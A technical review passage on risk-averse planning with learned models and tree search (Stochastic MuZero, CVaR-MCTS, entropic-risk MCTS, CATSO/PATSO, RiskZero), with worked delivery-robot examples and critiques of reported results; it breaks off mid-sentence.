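*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic latent model, like the kind MuZero uses, predicts the average next value correctly even in a random environment. For example, if the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.98 and −60 with probability 0.02, its average value is 8.6, and a connected latent space contains a point worth exactly that.

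A deterministic model can carry information about the tail if its reward and value networks output distributions instead of means. The latent state then represents "somewhere on the fast route", and the value network assigns a 2% probability to a return of −60. RiskZero relies on this kind of deterministic dynamics. However, separate distributions at each step don't specify which outcomes occur together. Suppose two successive rewards are each −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and always take the same value. The CVaR of their sum at 10% is −2, but a planner that samples the two rewards independently gets −1.1.

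A deterministic model also cannot let a later action depend on a chance outcome. Suppose the robot can see the danger on the 2% of mornings that would end in an accident, and then turns back for a return of 0. The fast route's CVaR at 5% is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 6, so the safe route is better. But in the stored data, every robot that continued delivered its parcel. A deterministic model therefore predicts a certain return of 10 for "fast route, then continue", and a planner that searches two steps ahead takes the fast route. Searching only one step ahead would have given the correct CVaR of 6. The error in the mean is much smaller, at 10 instead of 9.8. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this error in MuZero and finds that the policy network often limits the damage by steering the search away from misleading branches. The policy network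 does not help here, because continuing is by far the most common action.

Stochastic MuZero, which Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced, gives chance its own step in the model:

1. A network combines the latent state and the action into an "afterstate", the situation after the agent has acted but before chance has intervened.
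2. Another network predicts the afterstate's value and a probability for each of a fixed number of codes, which stand for the possible chance outcomes.
3. The search draws a code according to these probabilities.
4. The dynamics network combines the afterstate and the code into the next latent state.

During Stochastic MuZero's training, an encoder assigns each observed outcome to a code. Its search tree alternates between the agent's choices and chance events. Stochastic MuZero kept MuZero's strength in Go and matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the puzzle game 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts its average 2048 score at about 510,000. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already combined discrete codes with a tree search over both actions and chance.

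A model of this kind can give an accident its own code, probability and branch, so the robot can turn back on that branch alone. But the number of codes is fixed, so a rare outcome may share a code with a common one. Even if the accident has its own code, a short search may never sample it. Chance branches also widen the tree, which leaves fewer simulations for looking ahead.

The model can also draw the next latent state from a normal distribution, as Voelcker and colleagues do in some of their experiments. This distribution has a single peak, but it can still represent the accident if the value network's output switches from 10 to −60 about two standard deviations from the centre. For an accident with a probability of 0.0001, the switch has to be 3.7 standard deviations out, where the model almost never samples during training.

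### How training can remove the randomness

Voelcker and colleagues found that the usual losses discourage a random model from staying random. MuZero-style training compares the value of a sampled next state with a target from the real one. Suppose the two possible next states on the fast route are "delivered", worth 10, and "accident", worth −60. The average squared differences are:

| Model's prediction | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
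|---|---|---|
| "delivered" 98%, "accident" 2% (correct) | 192 | 96 |
| always "delivered" | 98 | 98 |
| always an invented state worth 8.6 | 96 | 96 |

The correct model has the highest usual loss, higher even than a model that never predicts accidents, because it often samples one outcome when the other occurred. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's own predicted values, estimated from two or more samples. This removes the penalty on randomness but doesn't reward the right amount of it, so the correct model only ties with the model that predicts the invented state.

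This loss also distorts the values if nothing else trains them. The real outcome is independent of the sampled one, so "accident" has a target of 10 in 98 cases out of 100, and its value drifts towards 8.6 even with a perfect model. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the values separately on real transitions.

On small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven simulated control tasks, it clearly improved MuZero-style training for humanoid robots and made less difference for robot dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones with the dogs, although the simulator is deterministic. All these tests concern average returns rather than the tails of the return distribution.

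The loss that Kastner and colleagues use for neural networks has the same form, with a list of statistics in place of the value. If the statistics are quantiles, the prediction with the lowest loss in the example is a state whose quantiles are all 8.6, which again omits the accident. This probably matters less for stock prices, which mostly move in small steps, than for sudden accidents.

### The small weight of rare events

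Maximum-likelihood training avoids this bias, since the true probabilities give the lowest average loss. But the loss hardly changes when the model gets a rare event wrong. If an accident has a probability of 0.001 and the model predicts 0.0005, the average loss per transition rises by about 0.0002, the same as for predicting a 49% chance of heads for a fair coin. If the fast route has this accident probability, the same error raises the estimated CVaR at 2% from 6.5 to 8.25, and the robot switches from the safe route to the fast one. A network with limited capacity can often reduce its loss more by improving its predictions of ordinary traffic.

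The data also contain few examples of rare events. An event with a probability of 0.001 per transition appears 10 times on average in 10,000 transitions, but about 7% of datasets that size contain it five times or fewer. A model that fits one of those datasets perfectly will estimate the risk at half its true value or less.

Collecting more accidents on purpose, for example by driving dangerously in a simulator, helps the model learn what an accident leads to, but it also distorts how often accidents appear in the data. If the designer repeats every accident 100 times in the training data, the model learns a probability of about 9% instead of 0.1%. Giving each copy a hundredth of the weight restores the right frequency, but the estimate is still based on ten real accidents.

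Recent work has made more progress on simulating what rare events look like than on estimating how often they happen. Waymo (2026) generates driving scenes with a tornado or an elephant on the road, using a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Such scenes can test a driving system, but they don't show how likely the events are. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* observes that generated futures can look convincing while departing from the true dynamics. It hypothesizes that this happens mostly where training data are sparse, and it uses simple measures of data coverage to detect such regions and collect more data there. That helps with situations the agent has seldom visited, but it can miss a rare outcome of a common action, because the region may already have plenty of data.

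Forecasters have changed the training objective to account for extreme events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) cites one method that penalises errors in the predicted frequency of such events, and another that adds an output for the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard description of values beyond a high threshold. In forecasting, the model doesn't choose actions. Planning makes the task harder because the planner searches for actions with high scores, and an action whose dangers the model fails to predict will score well.

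## Tree search that keeps distributions instead of averages

An accurate simulator produces accidents as often as they happen on real trips. To use these accidents in planning for the tail of the return distribution, the search must record more than the mean return for each action. It also needs a rule for choosing actions from that record and another for what to back up to earlier decisions.

### Scoring whole trajectories

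*Risk Aware And Multi-objective Decision Making With Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and Roijers, 2021) considers decisions that a person makes only once, such as choosing a treatment for an illness, where an average over many repetitions is a poor guide. Its search assigns a utility $u$ to each possible return and learns a posterior distribution over that utility instead of an average. The posterior represents which utilities are plausible given the simulations so far.

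*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 version of the method with two selection rules. One adds a UCT-style bonus to each action's score. The other is Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each action from its posterior and selects the action with the highest draw. Santos and colleagues point out that the bonus version amounts to ordinary tree search on a modified task. In this task, the state includes the rewards collected so far, and the only reward is the utility of the total, given at the end.

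This construction can help optimise static CVaR. With $u(G) = -\max(t - G, 0)$, the search minimises the average shortfall below a target $t$, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, but the right $t$ still has to be found.

### Limiting the probability of failure

In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) still maximise the agent's average return, but they require the probability of ever reaching a failure state, as defined by the designer, to stay below a threshold $\Delta$. Their algorithm, RAlph, resembles AlphaZero, but its predictor also estimates the probability of failure from each state.

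RAlph stores visit counts, average returns and the predictor's outputs. Its simulations select actions by average return plus a bonus and back up average returns, so risk doesn't affect them. When the agent has to make a real move, RAlph accounts for risk by solving a linear program over the whole tree to find the action probabilities that maximize estimated return within the risk threshold.

The solution can be a policy that chooses at random. Suppose the delivery robot may fail on at most 1% of trips. Its fast route has a 2% accident rate and an average return of 8.6, and its safe route always returns 8. A robot that must always make the same choice has to take the safe route. RAlph can choose the fast route with probability 1/2, which gives an accident rate of exactly 1% and raises the average return to 8.3.

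RAlph updates its risk threshold after each move. If the threshold is 3% and the robot survives a step with a 2% chance of an accident, the new threshold is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 1.02%. Like Bäuerle and Ott's remaining target, the updated threshold carries the original limit over to the next search.

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph in mazes with gold and traps, the largest with about 6.5 million states, and compared it with RAMCP, an earlier search that has no learned predictor. In the third maze, with a limit of 10% and 100 simulations per move, RAMCP failed in 65% of episodes and RAlph in 0.1%. Giving RAMCP 500 simulations reduced its failures only to 41%. The second maze shows the exchange between risk and return:

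| Limit on failure | Average return of RAlph | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 65.8 | 7.5% |
| none | 70.1 | 13.6% |

RAlph gives no formal guarantee because its risk estimates come from the predictor, which in these tests was a table with an entry for each state. The linear program also needs the exact transition probabilities, which a simulator that only samples outcomes doesn't provide. A limit on failure probability doesn't account for how much damage each failure does.

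### A CVaR limit on cost

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, separate rewards from costs and limit the tail of the costs. Their CVaR-MCTS maximises the average reward, provided that the CVaR of the total cost stays below a limit $\tau$. Since high costs are bad, CVaR here is the average of the highest $\alpha$ fraction. (Their own $\alpha$ of 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in the notation used here.)

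For each action, the search stores an average reward and an estimate of the CVaR of cost. Each node also has a multiplier $\lambda_s$, which acts as a price on risk, and a remaining budget $B_s$, which starts at $\tau$. With one kind of cost, the search selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \beta_R\, w(s,a) - \lambda_s\Big(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}(s,a) + \beta_C\, w(s,a) - B_s\Big), \qquad w(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

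After each simulation it updates the averages and the CVaR estimates, and then the other two numbers:

$$\lambda_s \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_s + \eta\,(\widehat{\text{CVaR}} - B_s)\big), \qquad B_s \leftarrow B_s - \widehat{\text{CVaR}}(s,a)$$

A simple example of how the multiplier works omits the exploration terms and sets the budget at 0.1. A delivery earns 10 by the fast route and 8 by the safe one, while an accident earns nothing and has a cost of 1. With a 2% chance of an accident, the fast route has an average reward of 9.8 and a CVaR of cost at 5% of 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. With $\eta = 0.1$, each simulation of the fast route raises the multiplier by 0.03. After 150 simulations, the multiplier reaches 4.5, and the penalty of 4.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 cancels the fast route's advantage. Each simulation of the safe route then lowers the multiplier by 0.01, so the search settles into taking the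 fast route a quarter of the time. That mixture has a CVaR of exactly 0.1, but the single action that the agent finally takes may depend on when the search stops.

Parts of the CVaR-MCTS design are questionable. Bäuerle and Ott reduce the agent's target by the rewards it has actually received. CVaR-MCTS instead subtracts an estimated CVaR from the budget. Its pseudocode does this after every simulation, so taken literally, it could use up the budget before the agent has moved. The exploration terms also offset each other. Zhang and colleagues set both $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ to $\sqrt{2}$ in their proofs, so the combined bonus is $(1-\lambda_s)\sqrt{2}\,w(s,a)$. When the multiplier $\lambda_s$ exceeds 1, the bonus becomes a penalty, and the search avoids actions it has rarely tried, including safe ones.

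Their second algorithm, Wasserstein-MCTS, allows for CVaR estimates that rest on too few samples. It replaces the estimate by

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}(s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\alpha\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The added term is the most that CVaR could rise if the true distribution lay within a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N(s)}$ from the observed one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the term is 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. A designer could estimate $\varepsilon_0$ by comparing simulated trajectories with real ones. But as written, the term depends on visits to the state, so it is the same for every action and cancels when the search compares them. It can affect the choice only through the multiplier. One of the proofs counts visits to each action instead, which would make rarely tried actions look worse.

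In a grid with hazard cells, both algorithms brought the CVaR of cost below the limit within 2,000 episodes, and ordinary tree search did not. Zhang and colleagues then ran seven algorithms in four simulated traffic scenarios, 30 times each. The highway results for the five tree searches, which include two earlier cautious ones, C-MCTS and Risk-Averse MCTS, are typical:

| Search | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost at 10% |
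|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Wasserstein-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

Wasserstein-MCTS came first on every measure in all four scenarios. But average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every algorithm in every scenario. A planner that maximised reward alone would therefore also minimise cost, so these tests involve no trade-off between the two. It is also unclear from these tests why ordinary search, which is designed to maximise average reward, earned only half as much reward as Wasserstein-MCTS.

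It is also hard to tell whether the algorithms met their limit of 0.2 per step (4 in total over 20 steps). If the CVaR figures are totals, even ordinary search stayed far below the limit, but if they are averages per step, no algorithm met it.

### Entropic risk in the tree

Santos and colleagues replace the average with entropic risk, which suits tree search because a planner can compute it backwards one step at a time. For each action in each state, their search stores a list of every discounted total that followed it in the simulations. They work with costs. For returns, the score of an action at depth $h$ with $n$ stored totals $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

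$$-\frac{1}{\beta_h} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta_h x_i}\right), \qquad \beta_h = \beta\gamma^h$$

The search selects the action with the highest sum of this score and a bonus, which in the experiments was

$$\sqrt{2}\;\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}}$$

This bonus leads to more exploration than UCT's. After 10,000 visits to a state and 100 to an action, the fraction is 1, while UCT's square root is 0.3. The convergence proofs depend on the larger bonus.

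At each node on the path, the backup adds the simulated total from that node onwards to the list for the action taken there. The search could keep a running average of the exponentials instead of the list, because the score depends only on that average. Ordinary search needs only minor changes to become risk-averse in this way.

A drawback is that bad returns from exploration stay in the stored distribution. Suppose an early decision leads to a later choice between a sure 10 and an action that returns −60, and the search tries the bad action once in 1,000 simulations. The average return of the early decision falls only to 9.93, but with $\beta_h = 0.1$ its entropic score falls to 2.6. The effect disappears with more simulations, but a more cautious agent needs more of them.

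Santos and colleagues tested the search on a problem with four states, where a safe action leads to a medium cost and a risky one to a low or a high cost. They ran 1,000 simulations per search, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and measured the entropic risk of the resulting costs (lower is better):

| β | Exact optimum | Santos and colleagues | Search of Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
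| 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 2.24 |
| 1.0 | 2.09 | 2.03 | 2.23 |

No search can beat the exact optimum, so the lower figures in the middle column are due to chance. At $\beta = 0.1$ the uncertainty is about ±0.3 to ±0.4, and the results don't show which method is better. At the two higher levels of $\beta$ the uncertainty is at most ±0.1, and the search of Santos and colleagues does better than the older method. We would expect this if feedback that arrives only at the end slows learning, but the evidence comes from a very small problem.

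### CATSO and PATSO: a distribution for every action

Trinh and colleagues developed two search algorithms that maximise CVaR directly, without a separate cost or limit. Both store a distribution for every action and a single number for every state.

CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) uses evenly spaced bins, like C51. Every bin starts with a count of 1, and each new sample adds 1 to the nearest bin. PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) stores the sampled values themselves, called particles, each with a count. When the list exceeds a maximum length, PATSO merges the two closest particles into their weighted average.

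A simulation goes through these steps:

1. At each state, draw a random distribution for every action. The bins or particles stay where they are, but their probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, which varies around the observed frequencies and varies less as counts grow.
2. Compute the CVaR of each drawn distribution and add the bonus $C\,N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}$. Follow the action with the highest sum.
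3. On reaching a new state, estimate its value with a simple fixed policy.
4. On the way back, give each action on the path one new sample, the reward plus $\gamma$ times the current value of the next state.
5. Set the value of each state on the path to the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by visits. This step uses the observed frequencies, not the random draws.

When the search ends, the agent takes the action at the root with the highest observed CVaR.

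The random draws in step 1 keep the search from giving up on an action too early. Suppose PATSO has tried the fast route 50 times and seen one accident. The observed accident rate is 2%, which gives a CVaR at 5% of −18. One draw may put the accident probability at 1%, for a CVaR of −4, and another may put it at 4%, for a CVaR of −46. In about 7% of draws, the accident probability is so low that the fast route scores above 8 and beats the safe route even without a bonus.

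Before the first accident, PATSO has only one particle, at 10, so every draw gives the fast route a CVaR of 10, and only the bonus can lead the search to try alternatives. CATSO with fixed bins is more cautious at this stage because each low bin starts with a count of 1. With 101 bins, an action that has returned the highest value 1,000 times still has 100 starting counts in lower bins. These make up about 9% of the total, so the action's worst 5% consists entirely of outcomes that never happened.

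In their experiments, Trinh and colleagues replaced the fixed bins with a range that started at 0 to 0.01 and widened whenever a sample fell outside it. Before the first accident on the fast route, this version has no bin below 0, so it can't assign any probability to a loss of 60. After an accident, the range extends down to −60, and the starting counts give every value in between some probability too.

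PATSO's merging tends to make an action look safer than it is. When PATSO merges particles at −60 and −50 with equal counts into one at −55, the mean stays the same but the worst outcome disappears. Replacing values by their average can only narrow a distribution, so merging never lowers CVaR. C51's projection, by contrast, errs on the cautious side. In tests, longer lists reduced the error from merging, but beyond a moderate length they improved planning very little.

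The backup in steps 4 and 5 makes this a search for nested CVaR, because each sample already contains a risk score. Suppose the robot first loads its parcel, for a reward of −1, and then has to take the fast route, with $\gamma = 0.9$. As the estimate of the route's CVaR approaches −18, the samples for "load" approach −1 + 0.9 × (−18) = −17.2. Actual trips return 8 or −55. So the stored distribution describes the next reward plus the discounted risk score of what follows, not the returns of complete trips.

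Early in the search, two features of the backup can make an action look worse than it is. First, the value of a state includes actions that the search tried only to explore. If a tenth of the visits went to an action with a CVaR of −18 and the rest to one with 8, the state scores 5.4, although the agent would always choose the better action. Second, the backup keeps old samples after the estimates behind them have improved. If the first 500 of 10,000 samples are too low, they have little effect on the mean but can make up the entire worst 5%.

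### Results on five small tasks

Trinh and colleagues compared both algorithms with UCT and two variants that back up the maximum or a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. Each algorithm ran with 50 random seeds and between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, followed by 200 evaluation runs per seed. The tasks were:

- **Treasure:** take a sure 2, or enter a risky branch, where the agent sees an unreliable hint and then either gives up for −1 or goes on to win 500 with probability 0.4 and lose 10 otherwise.
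- **Vehicle:** cross a road network in which each type of road has its own random costs.
- **Windy shortcut:** walk to a goal by a long safe path or a short one beside a cliff, where each windy cell has a 2% chance of pushing the agent over.
- **Betting:** choose six times what fraction of one's money to bet.
- **Guarded maze:** take a long safe path, or a short one past a guard whose random reward can be as low as −60.

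The two variants performed almost exactly like UCT, so the table leaves them out:

| Task | Search | Value gap | CVaR of return | Catastrophes per 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure (α = 0.25) | UCT | 12.000 | −10.00 | 119.84 |
| | CATSO | 0.020 | 2.00 | 0 |
| | PATSO | 0.000 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Vehicle (α = 0.05) | UCT | 7.574 | −31.70 | 2.78 |
| | CATSO | 1.428 | −31.37 | 3.36 |
| | PATSO | 5.059 | −28.24 | 0 |
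| Windy shortcut (α = 0.05) | UCT | 20.000 | −14.55 | 8.08 |
| | CATSO | 0.528 | 0.00 | 0 |
| | PATSO | 2.748 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Betting (α = 0.25) | UCT | 0.062 | −16.00 | 21.12 |
| | CATSO | 0.024 | −5.61 | 2.02 |
| | PATSO | 0.008 | −13.71 | 8.46 |
| Guarded maze (α = 0.25) | UCT | 0.126 | −0.132 | 61.70 |
| | CATSO | 0.012 | −0.042 | 1.32 |
| | PATSO | 0.033 | −0.039 | 0 |

The value gap is the difference between the best possible nested CVaR and the search's estimate at the root. The CVaR of return is the static CVaR of the evaluation runs, which is a different objective from the nested CVaR that the search optimises.

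In the treasure task, the windy shortcut and the maze, both algorithms prevented nearly all catastrophes. In the betting task, CATSO reduced bankruptcies from about 21 to 2, while PATSO reduced them only to 8. CATSO's CVaR in the betting task varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.6.

The vehicle task is the clearest failure. CATSO had by far the smallest value gap, but its CVaR was barely better than UCT's. It also had slightly more catastrophes (3.36 compared with 2.78), though the difference is small enough to be chance, so CATSO appears to have been no safer than ordinary search. PATSO had no catastrophes, although its value gap was more than three times CATSO's. In the betting task, PATSO had the smaller value gap but the worse outcomes, so a good estimate of the value at the root evidently does not guarantee a good decision.

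The costs of the roads help to explain the vehicle results. On each segment, the low and the high cost each have a probability of 40%, and the middle one 20%:

| Road | Possible costs | Average cost | CVaR of cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Street | 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Main road | 3, 4, 7 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Highway | 1, 2, 10 | 4.8 | 10 |

Trinh and colleagues describe the highway's large cost as rare, but it occurs on 40% of segments. This makes the highway's average cost higher than that of a street or a lane, so even a planner that considers only average cost has good reason to avoid it. That probably explains why UCT had few catastrophes. Nested CVaR at 5% treats the highest cost as certain on every segment and so favours lanes. PATSO's CVaR of −28.24 is close to the cost of seven lanes (28), whereas seven streets would cost only 23.8 on average.

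The comparison also includes no competing algorithm designed to avoid risk, so it doesn't show whether CATSO and PATSO improve on earlier risk-averse searches. Trinh and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each task from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 while tuning the algorithms. Since $\alpha$ also defines the score, tuning it changes both the planner and the test. They report that ordinary search remains competitive on average return, but their full results list no averages, so for most tasks readers can't tell how much avoiding risk lowered the average return.

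### The price of caution

In the treasure task, going on to the treasure returns 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194 on average. CATSO and PATSO both take the sure 2 instead, giving up an average of 192 points to avoid a possible loss of 10. This is the correct choice for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ because the gamble fails 60% of the time, so the worst quarter of its outcomes are all failures.

A planner that maximises CVaR rejects the gamble at any $\alpha$ below about 0.61. At or below 0.6, it would reject the gamble however large the prize. A planner that maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR accepts the gamble unless CVaR has more than 94% of the weight.

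Whether the refusal is sensible depends on how often the agent faces the choice and what happens after a loss. Suppose the same choice comes up ten times, with independent results and no discounting. Taking the sure option every time gives 20. The probability that all ten gambles fail is only 0.6%, and the static CVaR of their total at $\alpha = 0.25$ is about 982. A planner using nested CVaR still scores the ten gambles at −100 and refuses them all. But if the first failure ended the whole sequence, 60% of the sequences would stop at once with −10, and a planner using static CVaR would also choose the sure 20.

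## RiskZero: searching for low tail risk inside a learned model

CATSO and PATSO need a simulator to supply outcomes. *RiskZero*, which Yousef Yassin and Junfeng Wen presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead runs risk-averse search in a model that the agent learns from experience. Yassin and Wen call it the first MuZero-family method for risk-sensitive decisions. Its objective is static, whereas CATSO and PATSO maximise nested CVaR.

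### Six learned parts

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | the observations so far | a starting latent state |
| Dynamics | a latent state and an action | one next latent state |
| Policy | a latent state | a probability for each action |
| Reward | a latent state and an action | a distribution of the next reward |
| Value | a latent state | a distribution of the return from there on |
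| Past return | the observations and actions so far | a distribution of the return accumulated so far |

The first three parts serve the same purpose as in MuZero. The reward and value networks output distributions where MuZero's search uses single numbers, and the past-return network is new.

ÚFAL's *NPFL139, Lecture 12*, from a university course on reinforcement learning, notes that MuZero trains its value prediction in Atari over 601 categories, which can be regarded as distributional learning. The categories were meant to make training more stable, and the search uses only their mean. Their lower end wouldn't give a usable CVaR either, because MuZero's training target adds a few observed rewards to a later search value, which is an average. If the fast route, with its 2% chance of −60, lies beyond the observed rewards, it enters every target as 8.6, and the learned distribution leaves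 out the accident.

### One simulation, step by step

Suppose the agent has taken $t$ steps in the real environment, and the search follows a path of $\ell$ actions from there. RiskZero builds $D$ samples of the whole trajectory's return. Sample $j$ is

$$z_j = \eta_j + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} \gamma^{t+k}\, r_j^k + \gamma^{t+\ell}\, v_j$$

where $\eta_j$ is a sample of the past return, $r_j^k$ a sample of the reward for step $k$ of the path, and $v_j$ a sample of the return after the path ends. A simulation goes as follows:

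1. Encode the observations so far into the latent state at the root, and draw $D$ samples of the past return.
2. Walk down the tree, drawing $D$ samples of the reward for each action on the way.
3. At the edge of the tree, add a new latent state (the leaf). Draw $D$ samples of the last reward and $D$ of the leaf's value.
4. Add the samples with the same number, which gives $D$ totals.
5. Sort the totals and weight them according to the risk measure. The weighted sum is the score of the path.
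6. Pass the score back up the path to update the estimate for each action on it.

The search draws a sample by picking a random level $u$ between 0 and 1 and taking the $u$-quantile of the distribution, a method called inverse transform sampling.

Take a robot that has made one move and a search path with two actions. With $D = 10$ and, to keep the numbers short, $\gamma = 0.5$, the first reward counts for 0.5, the second for 0.25 and the leaf value for 0.125:

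| Sample | Past return | First reward | Second reward | Leaf value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 80 | 8 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 7 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −160 | −21 |
| 6 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 80 | 6 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 9 |
| 8 | −3 | 0 | −4 | 80 | 6 |
| 9 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 80 | 7 |
| 10 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 80 | 5 |

From lowest to highest, the totals are −21, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the average of the two lowest, −8. When $\alpha D$ isn't a whole number, the last total included counts only partly, as it does in Trinh and colleagues' stored distributions. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the two lowest totals each get a weight of 0.4 and the third gets 0.2, so the score is −5.2.

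The mean of the ten totals is 4.4. If another path always gave a total of 4, a risk-neutral search would choose the risky path, but RiskZero would choose the certain one at either level.

Switching to another risk measure changes only the weights. For a distortion measure with function $g$, the total in place $i$ gets the weight $g(i/D) - g((i-1)/D)$. For CVaR, $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha,\, 1)$. Under an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.2, the path scores −1.8.

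### Too few samples make a path look safe

Ten samples are not enough for a rare accident. On the fast route, ten draws contain no accident 82% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the score is then the lowest of the ten draws, which is usually 10 and sometimes −60. The average score depends on $D$:

| Samples per simulation | Average score of the fast route |
|---|---|
| 10 | −2.8 |
| 20 | −13.3 |
| 100 | −17.7 |
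| true CVaR at 5% | −18 |

Running more simulations doesn't correct this error. If the search averages the scores of repeated simulations, as MuZero does with its results, the average converges to −2.8 when $D = 10$. For CVaR, the average score from a finite sample is never below the true value, so a small $D$ makes the planner accept too much risk.

The remedy takes fairly little computation as long as the dynamics are deterministic, because the search computes each new latent state once, however many samples it then draws. Yassin and Wen report that Gumbel selection needed fewer of these samples than MuZero's older selection rule and learned from less experience.

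### Why the past return belongs in the total

The agent's past return affects a choice only when that return is uncertain. If the agent knew it exactly, adding it would shift every option's score by the same amount, by translation invariance, and leave their order unchanged.

Suppose a robot lost either 10 points or nothing early in a trip, with equal chance. It now chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that adds 4 points or subtracts 2, also with equal chance. There is no discounting and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the robot considers only future rewards, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the robot would refuse it. But over the whole trip, gambling gives −12, −6, −2 or 4, with a CVaR of −9, while the sure 0 gives −10 or 0, with a CVaR of −10. The robot should gamble, because the worst half of outcomes come from trips on which it lost the 10 points, and the gamble raises the average on those trips.

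Discounting from the start of the trajectory puts past and future rewards on the same scale. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three steps already taken, a gamble that yields +4 or −2 changes the return from the start by only +0.5 or −0.25.

RiskZero's past-return network takes in observations and actions but not rewards. Unless the observations show what the robot paid, the network gives the same distribution for a robot that paid the toll and one that didn't, so both make the same choice. Leaving out rewards fits the objective, even though the robot could add them up. When transitions are deterministic, a fixed deterministic policy visits the same states on every trip. Reaching the choice therefore rules out no trips, and the distribution of total returns is the same there as at the start. The agent can use the same $\alpha$ at both points without reversing its plan.

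The cost is that the agent can't adapt to its luck. In the table, the last policy gambles only if it paid the toll:

| Gamble on offer | CVaR if it always takes 0 | CVaR if it always gambles | CVaR if it gambles only after the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 or −2 | −10 | −9 | −9 |
| +8 or −6 | −10 | −11 | −9 |

With the larger gamble, adapting improves the result by one point. If the robot has paid the toll, it gains on average from gambling. If it hasn't, gambling can't improve its outcomes in the tail, so it should keep what it has. Bäuerle and Ott's remaining target would distinguish these two cases. RiskZero searches for the best stationary policy, so it gets only −10 in this example.

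### How the scores steer the search

RiskZero keeps Gumbel MuZero's way of choosing at the root, with the risk score in place of the average result. Take the risky path from the worked example and the alternative with a certain total of 4, and suppose they begin with different actions. The policy network slightly favours the risky action, so its logit plus random Gumbel number is 2.1, compared with 1.4 for the certain one. If, for simplicity, the search adds the estimates without rescaling them, the final comparison is:

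| Estimate added | Risky action | Certain action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 + 4.4 = 6.5 | 1.4 + 4 = 5.4 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 2.1 − 8 = −5.9 | 1.4 + 4 = 5.4 |

With CVaR, the search discards the risky action. The policy network learns from the search, so it makes such actions less likely, and the next search starts with more cautious candidates. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's search contributes most during learning, so this effect on the policy may matter more than making any single decision more cautious.

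Rescaling could weaken the effect. If RiskZero rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, as MuZero does, and one path in the tree scores −1,000, the scores of −8 and 4 become 0.988 and 1. The policy network's slight preference could then outweigh a difference that matters a lot to the designer.

An action's estimate may also combine several later paths. Trinh and colleagues note that their search averages the CVaRs of such paths, which is not the same as taking the CVaR of the mixture. If half the simulations after an action lead to a sure 10 and half to a sure −10, the average CVaR at 50% is 0, but a policy that took each path half the time would have a CVaR of −10. The difference disappears when the policy always takes one path, and Yassin and Wen prove that both ways of scoring give the same optimal deterministic policies.

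### Separate draws can hide a shared cause

RiskZero samples rewards and leaf values separately, so its samples don't preserve any correlation between them. Suppose the next reward and the value after it are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. If the two always have the same sign, the total is 2 or −2, and its CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of outcomes, is −2. Separate draws produce −2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The worst half of these totals averages −1, so the search underestimates the loss by half.

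The search would make the opposite mistake if the signs always differed, because the total would then always be 0. Using the same random level $u$ for both draws doesn't solve the problem either:

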